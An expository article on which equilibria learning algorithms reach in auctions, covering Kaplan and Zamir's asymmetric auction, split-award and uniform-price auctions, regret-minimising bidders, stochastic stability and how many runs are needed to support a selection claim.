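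The weak bidder's loss of 16.9% is tiny in absolute terms. In Equilibrium 2 he wins only one auction in ten, at a small profit, and earns 0.0033 on average, so the loss is less than 0.0006. Bidding errors of about 0.012 by the types that can win are enough to cause it.

This loss varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.231 and a mean of 0.169. Because the loss can't be negative, apart from sampling error, a spread this wide means that the weak bidder lost about 45% or more in at least one run. His learned bids in such a run would have done badly against the strong bidder of Equilibrium 2. They may still have suited the strong bidder he trained against, since his average loss against learned rivals was only 2.3%. This could happen if the run settled near another equilibrium in the continuum, but he may also simply have learned badly.

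Bichler, Kohring and Heidekrüger attribute his errors to a lack of feedback. He has a chance of winning only when his value is in about the highest fifth, so his network learns nothing from the rest. This explains why his bids at low values are far from Kaplan and Zamir's. It explains his loss only indirectly, because a losing bid costs him nothing, however odd it is. The loss must come from imprecise bids at high values, or from bids at low values that win at a price above his value.

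The low types also overbid by more than Equilibrium 2 requires. If they made only the smallest overbids that would keep the strong bidder from bidding below 0.4, the weak bidder's bid function would be 0.151 away from Kaplan and Zamir's. In every run, the weak bidder's function was closer to Kaplan and Zamir's than that. Equilibrium 1 would have allowed the low types to keep their truthful starting bids. Payoff dominance and the exclusion of dominated bids both select Equilibrium 1, so both would have predicted the wrong outcome.

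### Splitting an order between two suppliers

In a split-award auction, a buyer either gives one of two suppliers the whole order or gives each of them half. James Anton and Dennis Yao analysed the equilibria of such an auction in 1992. In the version that Bichler, Kohring and Heidekrüger use, filling the whole order costs a supplier θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 1.4. Each supplier knows only its own θ. Filling half the order costs Cθ, where C = 0.3. Splitting the order therefore always lowers the total production cost, because producing two halves costs at most 0.84 and producing the whole order at one supplier costs at least 1.

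Each supplier quotes one price for half the order and another for all of it. The buyer chooses the cheapest way to cover the order and pays the prices quoted.

In the winner-takes-all equilibrium, the suppliers compete only for the whole order. A supplier with cost θ quotes 0.7 + θ/2 for the whole order, as it would in an ordinary first-price auction, and 0.3 less for half. These half-order prices are so high that the buyer never splits the order. Neither supplier can change this alone, because to make a split cheaper than the rival's price for the whole, it would have to offer its half for less than 0.3, the lowest cost any supplier can have.

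In a pooling equilibrium, both suppliers quote the same price p for half the order, whatever their costs, and the buyer always splits. Two conditions limit p. A supplier with the highest cost must not lose money, so

p ≥ 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42.

A supplier must also not want to take the whole order by quoting slightly less than 2p for it. That would earn it 2p − θ instead of p − 0.3θ, so it prefers to share if p ≤ 0.7θ. The supplier most tempted to take everything is the one with the lowest cost, θ = 1, which gives

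p ≤ 0.7.

Every price from 0.42 to 0.70 is possible in equilibrium.

Prices for the whole order never win in these equilibria, but they can be neither too low nor too high. If they were below 2p, the buyer would not split the order. If they were far above 2p, a supplier could raise its price for half and still win it. Suppose p is 0.70 and a supplier with the highest cost considers asking 0.98 for half. This would double its margin from 0.28 to 0.56, so it refrains only if it would lose the order at least half the time. At the higher price, the split would cost the buyer 0.98 + 0.70 = 1.68, so the rival must quote 1.68 or less for the whole order with a probability of at least ½. As in Kaplan and Zamir's auction, bids that never win determine which equilibria are possible, though here they keep the price from rising.

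| Equilibrium | Order goes to | Buyer pays on average | Each supplier's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | one supplier | 1.27 | 0.067 |
| Pooling at 0.42 | both | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Pooling at 0.70 | both | 1.40 | 0.34 |

The suppliers do best by far if they pool at 0.70. The buyer then pays more than under winner-takes-all, even though production costs are much lower. There are also some hybrid equilibria, and there may be others in which the suppliers randomise.

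Bichler, Kohring and Heidekrüger report that NPGA always ended close to pooling at 0.70. Prices for half the order were very near 0.70. Prices for the whole order lay within the range that supports a pooling equilibrium but drifted a little at random, because they did not affect anyone's payoff. The runs may not have started from truthful bids, since bnelearn has a separate rule for starting bids in this auction.

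Neither payoff dominance nor efficiency accounts for the results of both auctions. Payoff dominance fits the result in the suppliers' auction but not the one in Kaplan and Zamir's. Efficiency also fits the suppliers' result, because they always split the order. But it would have selected Equilibrium 3 in Kaplan and Zamir's auction, where the strong bidder always values the item more and Equilibrium 2 sometimes gives it to the weak bidder.

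### Profits above the best equilibrium

The suppliers earned 0.384 on average over the ten runs, 13% more than the 0.34 they would earn by pooling at 0.70. Half the order costs 0.36 on average to fill, so if the buyer always split the order, a profit of 0.384 means the average price was 0.744, above the highest possible pooling price. If the buyer sometimes gave the whole order to one supplier, the average price for half must have been even higher, because the suppliers' total profit is lower when one of them fills the whole order.

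At a common price of 0.744, a supplier with a cost near 1 would earn more by taking the whole order than by sharing it. With θ = 1, it earns 0.444 from sharing but could earn almost 0.488 by quoting just under 1.488 for everything. This gain shrinks as the cost rises and reaches zero at about 1.063. Costs fall below that level 16% of the time. Averaged over all costs, the gain is about 0.0035, or 0.9% of the best possible payoff.

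Bichler, Kohring and Heidekrüger report a relative utility loss below 2%, and a price of 0.744 would easily meet that standard. A 2% loss allows a common price of up to about 0.77, at which the suppliers would earn 20% more than in the best pooling equilibrium. Profits rise one for one with the price, but the loss grows only with the square of the excess over 0.70, because a slightly higher price gives few suppliers a reason to deviate, and those few would gain little by doing so.

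The reported figures are not quite consistent. The paper puts the learned prices for half the order only 0.025 from 0.70, but an average price of 0.744 would put them at least 0.044 away. One of the two figures may have been calculated differently from how the paper describes. If the distance of 0.025 is right, the average profit can't be above about 0.365. The price could still be slightly above the equilibrium range, with a loss of about 0.3%.

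A small utility loss here can't establish that the suppliers reached an exact equilibrium, or even that they earned as much as they would in one. The runs show that the suppliers learned to share the order at a high price, but predictions of what the buyer will pay based on these runs could be off by several per cent.

Anyone repeating the experiment should check which benchmark the software uses. In the public version of bnelearn, the setting for the payoff-dominant pooling equilibrium returns a price of 0.42, although the suppliers' best price is 0.70. The paper's benchmark profit of 0.34 clearly corresponds to a price of 0.70.

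### Demand reduction

Bidders can also learn to share in an ordinary sale. In a uniform-price auction, the seller offers several identical units and every winner pays the same price per unit, usually the highest losing bid. A bidder who wants several units may do better by bidding on fewer of them, because her bid for an extra unit can raise the price of all the units she wins. Economists call this demand reduction.

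Suppose four units are for sale. A strong bidder values her first four units at 1.8, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4. One weak bidder values his first two at 0.8 and 0.5, another values his at 0.7 and 0.4, and neither values any further unit more than his second. If everyone bids truthfully, the strong bidder wins three units, the first weak bidder wins one and the price is 0.7. The strong bidder earns 4.1 − 2.1 = 2. If she bids on only two units and the weak bidders on one each, there are only four positive bids, so the price is zero and she earns 3.2. If she then bid on a third unit, she would win it from the second weak bidder, but the price would return to 0.7 and her payoff to 2.

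Bichler, Kohring and Heidekrüger ran NPGA on auctions of this kind with 4, 8 and 12 units. Each auction had two weak bidders with values up to 1 and a strong bidder with values up to 2, and all of them began by bidding truthfully. With four units, the strong bidder learned to bid on two and each weak bidder on one, as in the example. The seller's revenue fell towards zero. Some efficiency was also lost, because a unit may go to a bidder who values it less. In the example, the bidders obtain 4.7 in total value instead of 4.9. The estimated utility loss was below 1% in every run.

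Nobody has a formula for the equilibria of these auctions, so the runs can't show how the learned outcome compares with the alternatives. Other ways of dividing the units may also be stable. If the weak bidders bid high enough, for instance, the strong bidder might have to accept a single unit. The result also depends on having enough units to share, since prices stayed high in other runs with few units and many bidders.

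For two bidders and two units, bnelearn includes two known equilibria. In one, each bidder bids her value for the first unit and zero for the second. In the other, each bids 1 for the first unit, whatever its value to her, and zero for the second. In both, each bidder gets one unit for free, so two runs could end with quite different bids but the same winners and payments.

### Packages of items

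In larger auctions too, some bids have no effect on the outcome, but others that look pointless do affect it. Bichler, Kohring and Heidekrüger tested an auction of two items in which one local bidder wants only item A, a second wants only item B, and a global bidder wants both. The rules favour the second local bidder, who always pays her Vickrey–Clarke–Groves price. If both local bidders win, the first pays the difference between that price and the global bid. In 2013, Marion Ott and Marissa Beck found an equilibrium in which the first local bidder bids more for the package of both items than it is worth to her.

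Suppose the first local bidder values A at 1, the second values B at 0.8, and the global bidder values both together at 1.2. If the first local bidder bids 1 for A and 1 for the package, the second pays 0.2 and the first pays 1. If the first raises her package bid to 1.4, the second pays 0.4, because the second bidder's presence now reduces the others' total value, as measured by their bids, by that amount. The first then pays only 0.8, so her losing package bid shifts 0.2 of her payment to the second bidder.

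NPGA found this strategy. Each bidder's average loss against equilibrium rivals was 0.05% or less, although the second local bidder's bids were 0.115 away from equilibrium on average. Most of that distance came from her package bid, which differed from the one in Ott and Beck's equilibrium but didn't affect winners or prices. Distance can therefore exaggerate how much a run differs from an equilibrium, just as a small utility loss can understate it.

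The two largest tests were auctions of eight items, one with six bidders and the other with seven. In the six-bidder auction, average losses were 1.7% for the bidders who wanted large packages and 2.3% for the rest. In the seven-bidder auction, they ranged from 0.9% to 3.8%. The standard deviations of average payoffs between runs were at most 0.004. Nobody knows the exact equilibria of these auctions, or how many there are, so this consistency may mean that learning tends to lead to one equilibrium or that only one exists.

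### Regret-minimising bidders in second-price auctions

Second-price auctions are a sharper test because they have many equilibria besides truthful bidding, which is weakly dominant. Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan studied them in *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2022). In their model, each user tells a software agent what the item is worth, and the agents bid against each other repeatedly using no-regret rules. When the agents use rules of the same type as Hedge, the one with the higher value ends up winning almost every time, but it pays less on average than the other bidder's value because the losing agent doesn't learn to bid truthfully.

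A small version of the 10-and-6 auction shows why. Suppose the only possible bids are 0 and 6, and the strong bidder wins ties. She gains 4 by bidding 6 instead of 0 if the weak bidder bids 6. He gains 6 by bidding 6 instead of 0 if she bids 0. Let p be her probability of bidding 6 and q his probability of bidding 0. If both use Hedge with very small steps, then

- p grows at the proportional rate 4(1 − p)(1 − q), and
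- q shrinks at the proportional rate 6(1 − p)(1 − q).

It follows that p³q² never changes, so it stays at 1/32 if both bidders start by choosing each bid half the time. As p approaches 1, q approaches the square root of 1/32, or about 0.18. Once the strong bidder always bids 6, both of the weak bidder's bids earn nothing, so he stops learning. He still bids 0 in 18% of rounds, so the average price is 4.94 instead of 6. Other starting probabilities would lead to other prices.

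The final strategies are an equilibrium, and neither bidder has any regret in the long run. But the weak bidder continues to make a dominated bid, because learning eliminates such a bid only while it lowers his payoff, and here it stops lowering his payoff before it is eliminated.

Kolumbus and Nisan's most surprising finding is that users can gain by misinforming their own agents. Suppose the strong bidder tells her agent that the item is worth 20. The agent then calculates the gain from bidding 6 as 14 instead of 4, so it moves to that bid faster and leaves the weak bidder less time to learn. Now p³q⁷ stays constant, q ends at 0.37, and the average price falls to 3.77. The usual case for truthfulness in second-price auctions therefore fails when learning agents do the bidding. In first-price auctions, however, Kolumbus and Nisan find that telling the agent the truth becomes a dominant strategy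 for users.

### Auctions with several rounds

*Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) extended the experiments to auctions that sell items one after another. Instead of NPGA, it used two standard reinforcement learning methods, REINFORCE and proximal policy optimisation, which make an action more likely when it has led to higher payoffs. When Pieroth and colleagues let each bidder learn separately, they found new equilibria in which bidders with the same distribution of values follow different strategies. Analysts of sequential auctions usually assume that such bidders follow the same strategy.

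Other researchers deliberately look for several equilibria. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies clock auctions, in which prices rise from round to round and bidders state what they would buy at each price. It discusses how to generate and interpret multiple equilibria, and uses learning agents to evaluate a change in the auction's rules. Runs that end at different equilibria are useful for this evaluation because a rule may improve one outcome and worsen another.

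## What decides which equilibrium learners reach?

Where a learning algorithm ends up can depend on choices that are not part of the auction, such as the starting bids, the bids the software accepts and how the bidders experiment. A researcher can change most of these one at a time to find out which matter.

### The starting point

Suppose that in the 10-and-6 second-price auction the strong bidder can bid only 0 or 10 and the weak bidder only 6 or 12. Their payoffs, with hers first, are:

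| | Weak bidder bids 6 | Weak bidder bids 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong bidder bids 0 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Strong bidder bids 10 | 4, 0 | 0, −4 |

Both (10, 6) and (0, 12) are equilibria, and both bids in the second are weakly dominated. Let p be the probability that she bids 10 and r the probability that he bids 6. Bidding 10 instead of 0 raises her expected payoff by 4r, and bidding 6 instead of 12 raises his by 4p. Under projected gradient ascent with step size η, p therefore rises by 2ηr in each round and r rises by 2ηp, until each reaches 1. So gradient ascent ends at (10, 6) from every start except p = r = 0, where it stays at (0, 12).

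Learners can take a long time to leave the dominated equilibrium (0, 12), and how long depends on the algorithm. With a step size of 0.01, gradient ascent takes about 200 rounds to raise both p and r from 0.01 to ½, and about 660 rounds if they start at one in a million. Hedge takes about 2,600 rounds from the first start and 25 million from the second, because it changes a bid's probability in proportion to its current size, so rare bids stay rare for much longer. A researcher who stopped the second Hedge run after a million rounds would find both bidders almost exactly at (0, 12), with utility losses of a few millionths, and might well report that learning had selected that equilibrium. A run started a little further away would show the bidders leaving it.

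The starting point does not affect the outcome here because (10, 6) is strict, meaning that either bidder would lose by changing their bid, and (0, 12) is not. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) find that strictness also matters in games where an informed sender chooses a signal and a receiver responds to it. They prove that an equilibrium in which every type of sender uses a different signal satisfies a local version of the Minty condition if and only if it is strict. Two common families of learning rules converge to such a strict equilibrium from any start close enough to it, so if a game has several, each attracts the learners that start near it. In their experiments, the outcome depended on the starting point for three of four algorithms when there were several equilibria in which all types send the same signal.

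Auctions are harder to predict because many of their equilibria aren't strict. Suppose that in a second-price auction the strong bidder bids 10 with probability p and 5 otherwise, while the weak bidder, who values the item at 6, can bid 0 or 12. If he bids 0, she gets the item for free with either bid, and if he bids 12, she loses with either. Her payoff never depends on her own bid, so she never changes p. By bidding 12, he gains 1 if she bids 5 and loses 4 if she bids 10, so he learns to bid 12 if p starts below 0.2 and to bid 0 if it starts above. With p = 0.1, he always wins in the end and pays 5.5 on average. With p = 0.5, she always wins and the seller gets nothing. If a hundred runs all started with her two bids equally likely, they would all end with her winning, even though he would win if they started with p = 0.1.

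Some researchers use this dependence on purpose. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (2026) describes a search for auction rules that raise the most revenue when bidders aren't truthful. Revenue isn't well defined if the same rules have several equilibria, so the method begins with rules close to those of a simultaneous first-price auction, finds an equilibrium and changes the rules in small steps. If the bidders start near one local equilibrium and the steps are small enough, they follow it as it shifts. The search then compares rules along one branch of equilibria, but bidders who began elsewhere might follow another branch and pay different amounts.

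### The bids the software accepts

Limits on bids can remove equilibria before any learning takes place. In Kaplan and Zamir's auction, a ban on bids above one's value leaves only the outcome of Equilibrium 1. A single upper limit for all bidders is much weaker, because bidders with low values can still bid above their own value. Bürgermeister and colleagues use such a limit, allowing bids between zero and the highest possible value, on the grounds that rational bidders never overbid. In Kaplan and Zamir's auction, a common limit of 5 would leave all three equilibria in place.

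A small change in the bid limit can remove equilibria. In the 10-and-6 second-price auction, the weak bidder can win in equilibrium only by bidding at least 10, since otherwise the strong bidder would gain by outbidding him. A common limit of 10 still allows him to do this. With a limit of 9, the strong bidder can match any bid he makes, win the tie and gain at least 1, so he cannot win in any equilibrium.

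But a ban on overbidding can still leave more than one equilibrium price. Kolumbus and Nisan ran a second-price auction between agents with values of 1 and 0.5 and barred them from bidding above those values. The winner still paid only about 0.27 on average. The ban rules out equilibria in which the lower-value bidder wins, but it allows those in which the loser bids below its value.

The spacing of the bids and the rule for ties can also change the set of equilibria. Suppose the 10-and-6 auction is a first-price auction with whole-number bids, and the weak bidder must bid less than 6. If the strong bidder wins ties, both bid 5, and the only equilibrium price is 5. If a coin toss settles ties, the strong bidder would rather bid 6 and win for certain than bid 5 and win half the time, so the price is 6. With bids in cents, the same change in the rule would move the price by only a cent.

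A grid can also change the kind of strategy that bidders use in equilibrium. Bürgermeister and colleagues point out that even in a symmetric first-price auction, a grid eliminates the usual pure-strategy equilibrium, so learners should approach a set of mixed strategies instead. Reny and Zamir avoid problems with ties in their existence proof by using finite sets of bids in which no two bidders share a bid that could win. A programmer could do the same by restricting one bidder to even numbers of cents and the other to odd numbers. If halving the grid spacing or changing the tie rule moves the result by only about one step, the effect is harmless, but if a different bidder starts to win, the grid has helped to determine which equilibrium the learners reach.

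None of this explains the ten runs of Kaplan and Zamir's auction, where bidders could bid above their values and were not limited to a grid of bids.

### Missing feedback and noise

A learner that keeps losing may stop improving before it learns the best bid. In the earlier example with bids of only 0 and 6, this kept the average price at 4.94 instead of 6.

An initial period of random bidding can prevent this. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) studies whether bidders with low regret reach the truthful equilibrium. Kolumbus and Nisan report that they do if all of them first bid at random for long enough. In the small example, while both bidders choose 0 and 6 equally often, a bid of 6 earns the weak bidder 3 more per round on average than a bid of 0. If Hedge uses a step size of 0.01 and includes the earnings from these random rounds, 100 of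 them reduce his probability of bidding 0 to about 5% before normal learning begins. The price then settles at about 5.76, or at about 5.99 after 200 random rounds. The values, rules and learning formula are the same as before, but the loser has learned what to bid before his feedback disappears.

Random bids that continue throughout a run act like the trembles in equilibrium refinements, as long as rivals face them. In the auction with bids of 0 or 10 against 6 or 12, even bidders who start at exactly (0, 12) will leave it if each occasionally bids at random. But trembles don't always favour the same equilibrium, as the auction with one informed bidder showed, so the programmer's choice of noise may determine the result.

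NPGA instead adds noise when a bidder tests random changes to her own network. Her rivals never have to respond to these changes, so the changes don't act as trembles. But if a weak type bids just below the strong bidder's lowest bid, some of the changes will make it win, and it will lose money if its value is below the price. That gives it a reason to bid less. The noise should therefore discourage, at least slightly, the high losing bids that Equilibrium 2 requires, so it is a poor explanation of why the runs ended there. Repeating the runs with less noise would test this.

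Noise can even move learners away from every equilibrium if they experiment at the same time. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) studies this problem in sellers who set prices rather than bidders. Suppose each of two sellers has no costs and sells 12 − p + q/2 units when its own price is p and its rival's is q. In equilibrium both charge 8. If their experimental price changes are always identical and neither observes the other's price, each sees its sales fall by only half a unit when it raises its price by 1, because the rival's price has risen too. Each therefore underestimates how sensitive customers are to its price, and both end up charging 12, the price that maximises their joint profit. The paper shows that learning leads to the ordinary equilibrium if the sellers include all their rivals' prices in their estimates, even if the experiments are correlated.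 This can't work if the prices always move together exactly, as in the example, because a seller then can't separate their effects. In a simulated auction, giving each bidder a separate source of random numbers would guard against the same mistake.

### Why did the Kaplan–Zamir runs end near Equilibrium 2?

Both bidders began these runs by bidding their values, but that alone doesn't explain where they ended. Against a truthful weak bidder, a strong bidder with value v earns b(v − b)/5 on average by bidding b, so her best bid is v/2, between 3 and 3.5. In Kaplan and Zamir's Equilibrium 2, she never bids less than 4. Her bids started between 6 and 7, so they had to fall, and if the weak bidder had kept bidding truthfully at low values, she would have gained by bidding well below 4. To keep her bids from falling that far, he had to bid above his value at some values where he almost never won.

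His network may have raised those bids as a side effect. A property of Equilibrium 2 fits this conjecture well. When the weak bidder's value w is above 4, he bids w/2 + 2. If his network extends that straight line to all lower values, he bids 3 at value 2 and 2 at value 0. A strong bidder who bids b then wins with probability (2b − 4)/5 for every b from 2 to 4.5, and her best bid is v/2 + 1, as in Equilibrium 2. The two straight lines are therefore an equilibrium with the same winners and prices as Equilibrium 2.

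No other equilibrium in which both bidders sometimes win has this property. Substituting straight lines into the two equations for the continuum gives only one solution, and its lowest winning bid is 4. In their general treatment of uniform values, Kaplan and Zamir mention that some auctions have linear bid functions, and this auction with a minimum bid of 4 is an example. The equilibrium with a lowest winning bid of 4 therefore stands out from the rest of the continuum, but only for learners that favour straight lines.

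A simple model shows how such learners could get there. Suppose the weak bidder bids w/2 + c and the strong bidder bids v/2 + d, and each uses gradient ascent to adjust only the height of the line, c or d. Start with c = 1 and d = 0, so that she makes her best bids against a truthful rival. The weak types with values above 4 can win, and they would gain by bidding more. But he can raise their bids only by raising the whole line, which also raises the bids of the types that never win. The strong bidder now has more to gain from a higher bid, so she raises her line too. Their highest bids are equal at this start and remain equal, and both heights rise at the rate

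(4 − 2c)/5.

They stop rising when c = 2 and d = 1, which is Equilibrium 2. If their highest bids differ at the start, the gap closes along the way and the lines still end at Equilibrium 2. If the losing types had kept their truthful bids, nothing would have pushed her lowest bid above 3, and Equilibrium 1 would have been the natural result.

The measured distances agree with this account. On the scale of the experiment, Kaplan and Zamir's bid function for the weak bidder lies 0.052 from the extended straight line and an average of 0.054 from the weak bidder's learned bids. Many other bid functions lie equally far from Kaplan and Zamir's, so the agreement could be a coincidence. The model also fixes the slope of each line at one half, whereas a neural network can change the slope and bend the line.

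Two tests could separate these possibilities. The first is to check the weak bidder's learned bid at value 0, which should be about 0.2 on the experiment's scale if he extended the line, but 0.3 if he learned Kaplan and Zamir's function. The second is to replace his network with a table that stores a separate bid for each small range of values. Changing the bids of winning types would then no longer affect the bids of other types, which would mostly stay where they started, and the outcome should move towards Equilibrium 1. If it stayed near Equilibrium 2, the conjecture would be wrong.

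### Rare mistakes in the long run

So far, each run has settled on one outcome. If learners never entirely stop making mistakes, they will eventually leave any equilibrium, so the question is where they spend most of their time. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob answered this for one class of games in 1993, and Peyton Young answered it for another the same year. An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time learners spend there does not shrink to zero as the probability of a mistake goes to zero.

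Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, illustrate the idea with a game in which two players each choose action 1 or 2. Each earns 8 if both choose 1, and 6 if both choose 2. If their choices differ, the player who chose 1 earns nothing and the other earns 4. In a large population where everyone plays everyone else, action 2 is the better choice once more than 40% of the others choose it. With 100 players, it therefore takes about 40 simultaneous mistakes to move the population from action 1 to action 2, and about 60 to move it back.

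If every player makes a mistake with the same small probability ε, the first move has a probability of roughly ε⁴⁰ and the second roughly ε⁶⁰. As ε shrinks, the second move becomes ever rarer relative to the first, so the population spends almost all its time at action 2, although everyone would earn more at action 1. The long-run outcome therefore depends on the sizes of the basins of attraction rather than on the starting point, and here they favour the risk-dominant equilibrium.

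This conclusion depends on mistakes being equally likely everywhere. Bergin and Lipman observe that if mistakes represent experiments, players have little reason to experiment when everyone chooses action 1, because they already earn the highest payoff in the game. Suppose the probability of a mistake is ε² when most players choose action 1 and ε otherwise. Leaving action 1 then has a probability of roughly ε⁸⁰, against ε⁶⁰ for leaving action 2, which reverses the prediction. In a large population, any exponent above 1.5 is enough to reverse it. Making mistakes at action 1 a hundred times rarer is not enough, because a fixed multiple doesn't affect the comparison as ε goes to zero. Bergin and Lipman prove much more generally that adding small mistakes with suitably chosen probabilities can approximate any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes. Adding mistakes therefore selects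 an equilibrium only if one also has a reason to assume particular mistake rates.

The same reversal can occur in the auction where one bidder chooses between 0 and 10 and the other between 6 and 12. Suppose that in each round one bidder, chosen at random, reconsiders. The bidder keeps the current bid if it is already a best response and otherwise switches, but makes the opposite choice by mistake 1% of the time. One mistake by either bidder is enough to move them away from (0, 12), but moving from (10, 6) to (0, 12) takes two mistakes in quick succession. The bidders therefore spend only about 1% of the time at (0, 12). If they made mistakes at (0, 12) only once in a million rounds, but still 1% of the time everywhere else, they would spend about 99% of the time there.

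Such a low rate is hard to justify, since the strong bidder earns nothing at (0, 12) and has good reason to experiment. The result also depends on bidders keeping their current bids when they are indifferent. If they chose at random among equally good bids, the weak bidder would eventually move from 12 to 6 without making a mistake, and the strong bidder would then bid 10.

Economists have looked for principled ways to restrict the mistake rates. In van Damme and Weibull's *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (2002), players can reduce their chance of a mistake, but the effort lowers their payoff, so they take more care when a mistake would lose them more. In the game above, a player who deviates loses 4 if everyone else chooses action 1 and 6 if everyone else chooses action 2. Mistakes are therefore rarer at action 2, which supports the original prediction. *Evolution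 with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result depends on players considering what a mistake would lose them, not on the effort of taking care. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, defend the prediction differently. They show that if players interact only with their neighbours, then for any given pattern of mistake rates, the risk-dominant equilibrium is still selected once the population is large enough. Neither defence obviously applies to two bidding programs whose mistakes come from a fixed rule in their code.

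### Exploration that depends on payoffs

If the probability of exploring depends on how well a player is doing, the exploration rule itself can decide whom the outcome favours. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, prove this for a learning dynamic with four steps:

1. Each player holds a belief about how the others play and chooses a logit response to it, for many rounds.
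2. Now and then, a player tests this belief against what the others have actually done.
3. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random.
4. If it passes, the player may still explore by drawing a new one, with probability ξ^f(u).

Here u is the player's expected payoff, f is an increasing function that can differ between players, and ξ is a small number between 0 and 1. A higher payoff makes exploration less likely. As ξ goes to zero, the players spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria where the smallest f(u) is as large as possible. The player with the smallest f(u) is the most likely to upset an equilibrium, so the equilibria that last longest are those where this player's f(u) is highest.

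If all players use the same f, the rule favours the equilibrium with the highest minimum payoff. A player with a lower f than the others explores more and gains an advantage. In one of Yang and Wu's examples, two players want to meet, but the first prefers the opera and the second prefers football. If both use the same f, the two meeting places are equally stable in the limit. If the second player uses u − 0.1 instead of u, they meet at the football almost all the time.

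In an auction with entry costs, the learning rule can select a different equilibrium from the one risk dominance selects. In the earlier example, bidder 1 pays 0.2 to enter and bidder 2 pays 0.3. If only bidder 1 enters, the payoffs are 0.3 and 0, and if only bidder 2 enters, they are 0 and 0.2. Risk dominance selects the first equilibrium. Suppose bidder 1 uses f(u) = u + 1 and bidder 2 uses f(u) = u + 0.9. The smallest f(u) is 0.9 in the first equilibrium and 1 in the second, so the learning rule selects the second, in which the bidder with the higher cost enters. If the bidders exchange functions, the rule selects the first equilibrium instead. Because the exchange leaves the auction unchanged, it directly tests whether the functions cause the selection.

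The theorem describes a limit that may be far from any practical experiment. Suppose that only these two equilibria matter and that the players are equally likely to end up at either one after someone explores. The share of time they spend at the selected equilibrium is then:

| ξ | Time at the selected equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% |
| One in a million | 76% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 99% |

With ξ = 10⁻²⁰, it would take around 10¹⁸ tests before anyone explored at the less stable equilibrium. A larger difference between the two functions would make the selection stronger at moderate values of ξ. But a run of ordinary length might show only the equilibrium the players reached first.

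Logit responses also affect which equilibrium learners reach. In the auction where the strong bidder chooses between 0 and 10 and the weak bidder between 6 and 12, a strong bidder who expects 12 is indifferent, so her logit response is to bid 10 half the time. The weak bidder then does better with 6, which rules out (0, 12) whatever the exploration functions are.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, extend the theorem to games that last for many periods, where players see only noisy signals of what the others do. They apply it to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and can react to the recent past. This game may have many equilibria, some competitive and some in which firms restrict output to keep prices high. If all firms use the same exploration function, are patient enough, remember enough of the past and observe each other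 accurately enough, every stochastically stable outcome gives even the least profitable firm more than it would earn in the competitive equilibrium of a single period. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. The firms are not programmed to collude, but low profits make them explore, so competitive outcomes break down more often than collusive ones. Wang and Wu also find that a longer memory never lowers the smallest f(u) at the selected outcomes, because firms can ignore the extra history.

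## What evidence would show that learning selects an equilibrium?

The starting bids, the permitted bids and the exploration rule can all change where learners end up. A statement that learning selects equilibrium A could therefore mean any of these:

1. This algorithm reaches A from this starting point.
2. This algorithm reaches A from most starting points.
3. Many reasonable learners, including people, reach A.

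To support the claim about a single starting point, a researcher only has to repeat the run with different random numbers. For the claim about most starting points, she also has to vary the starting bids widely and report how she drew them, because what counts as "most" depends on the distribution. A claim about learners in general also requires tests of other algorithms and evidence of how people bid. The ten runs of Kaplan and Zamir's auction in *Learning Equilibria in Asymmetric Auction Games* all began with truthful bids, so their agreement supports only the claim about a single starting point.

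### How many runs are enough?

Suppose each run has a probability q of ending somewhere other than A. The probability that n independent runs all reach A is then (1 − q)ⁿ. If all of them do, the data rule out, at the 95% level, any q for which this probability is below 0.05. The upper bound on q is therefore

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If independent runs of a learning algorithm all reach the same outcome, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a different outcome is 26% for ten runs, 3% for a hundred and 0.3% for a thousand. Even if every run starts from truthful bids, ten runs that agree are compatible with another outcome that occurs a quarter of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once, a researcher needs 59 runs if it occurs in 5% of runs and 299 if it occurs in 1%.

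The bound applies only to the distribution of starting points she sampled. In one of the earlier second-price auctions, the strong bidder bids 10 with probability p and 5 otherwise, and the weak bidder ends up winning if p starts below 0.2. If each run draws p uniformly between 0 and 1, the weak bidder wins in a fifth of runs, and there is an 11% chance that none of ten runs ends this way. If p is instead the average of ten such draws, it falls below 0.2 only about once in 3,600 runs. A hundred runs would almost certainly all reach the same outcome, even though the auction and the learning rule have not changed. Random starting weights in a neural network may have a similar effect, since many different sets of weights produce much the same bid function.

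The runs also have to be independent, and the researcher has to count all of them. If two of twelve runs fail to settle and she reports only the ten that reached A, the bound of 26% is too low. The bound is also misleading if she first adjusted the algorithm's settings until the runs agreed.

### A test for Kaplan and Zamir's auction

A stronger test would try to make the learners end up somewhere else. For Kaplan and Zamir's auction, it could go as follows:

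1. List the known equilibria, each identified by its lowest winning bid m.
2. Train the networks to imitate the equilibria with m equal to 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, then let them learn from each of these starts and from random bid functions.
3. Repeat this with other algorithms, noise levels, grids of bids and types of network.
4. Check that the utility losses are small, and that the distance to the nearest equilibrium is small relative to the gaps between the equilibria in question.
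5. Change the final bids slightly and let learning continue.
6. Pair the strong bidder from one run with the weak bidder from another.

The starts on either side of Equilibrium 2, at 3.5 and 4.5, matter most. If both runs move to 4, learning favours Equilibrium 2 over its neighbours. If they stay where they began, the original runs ended near 4 because of the path they took from truthful bids. A run that seems to have stopped may be moving very slowly, like Hedge, which took 25 million rounds to leave a dominated equilibrium, so the researcher should check whether m is still changing in the same direction and extend the run if it is.

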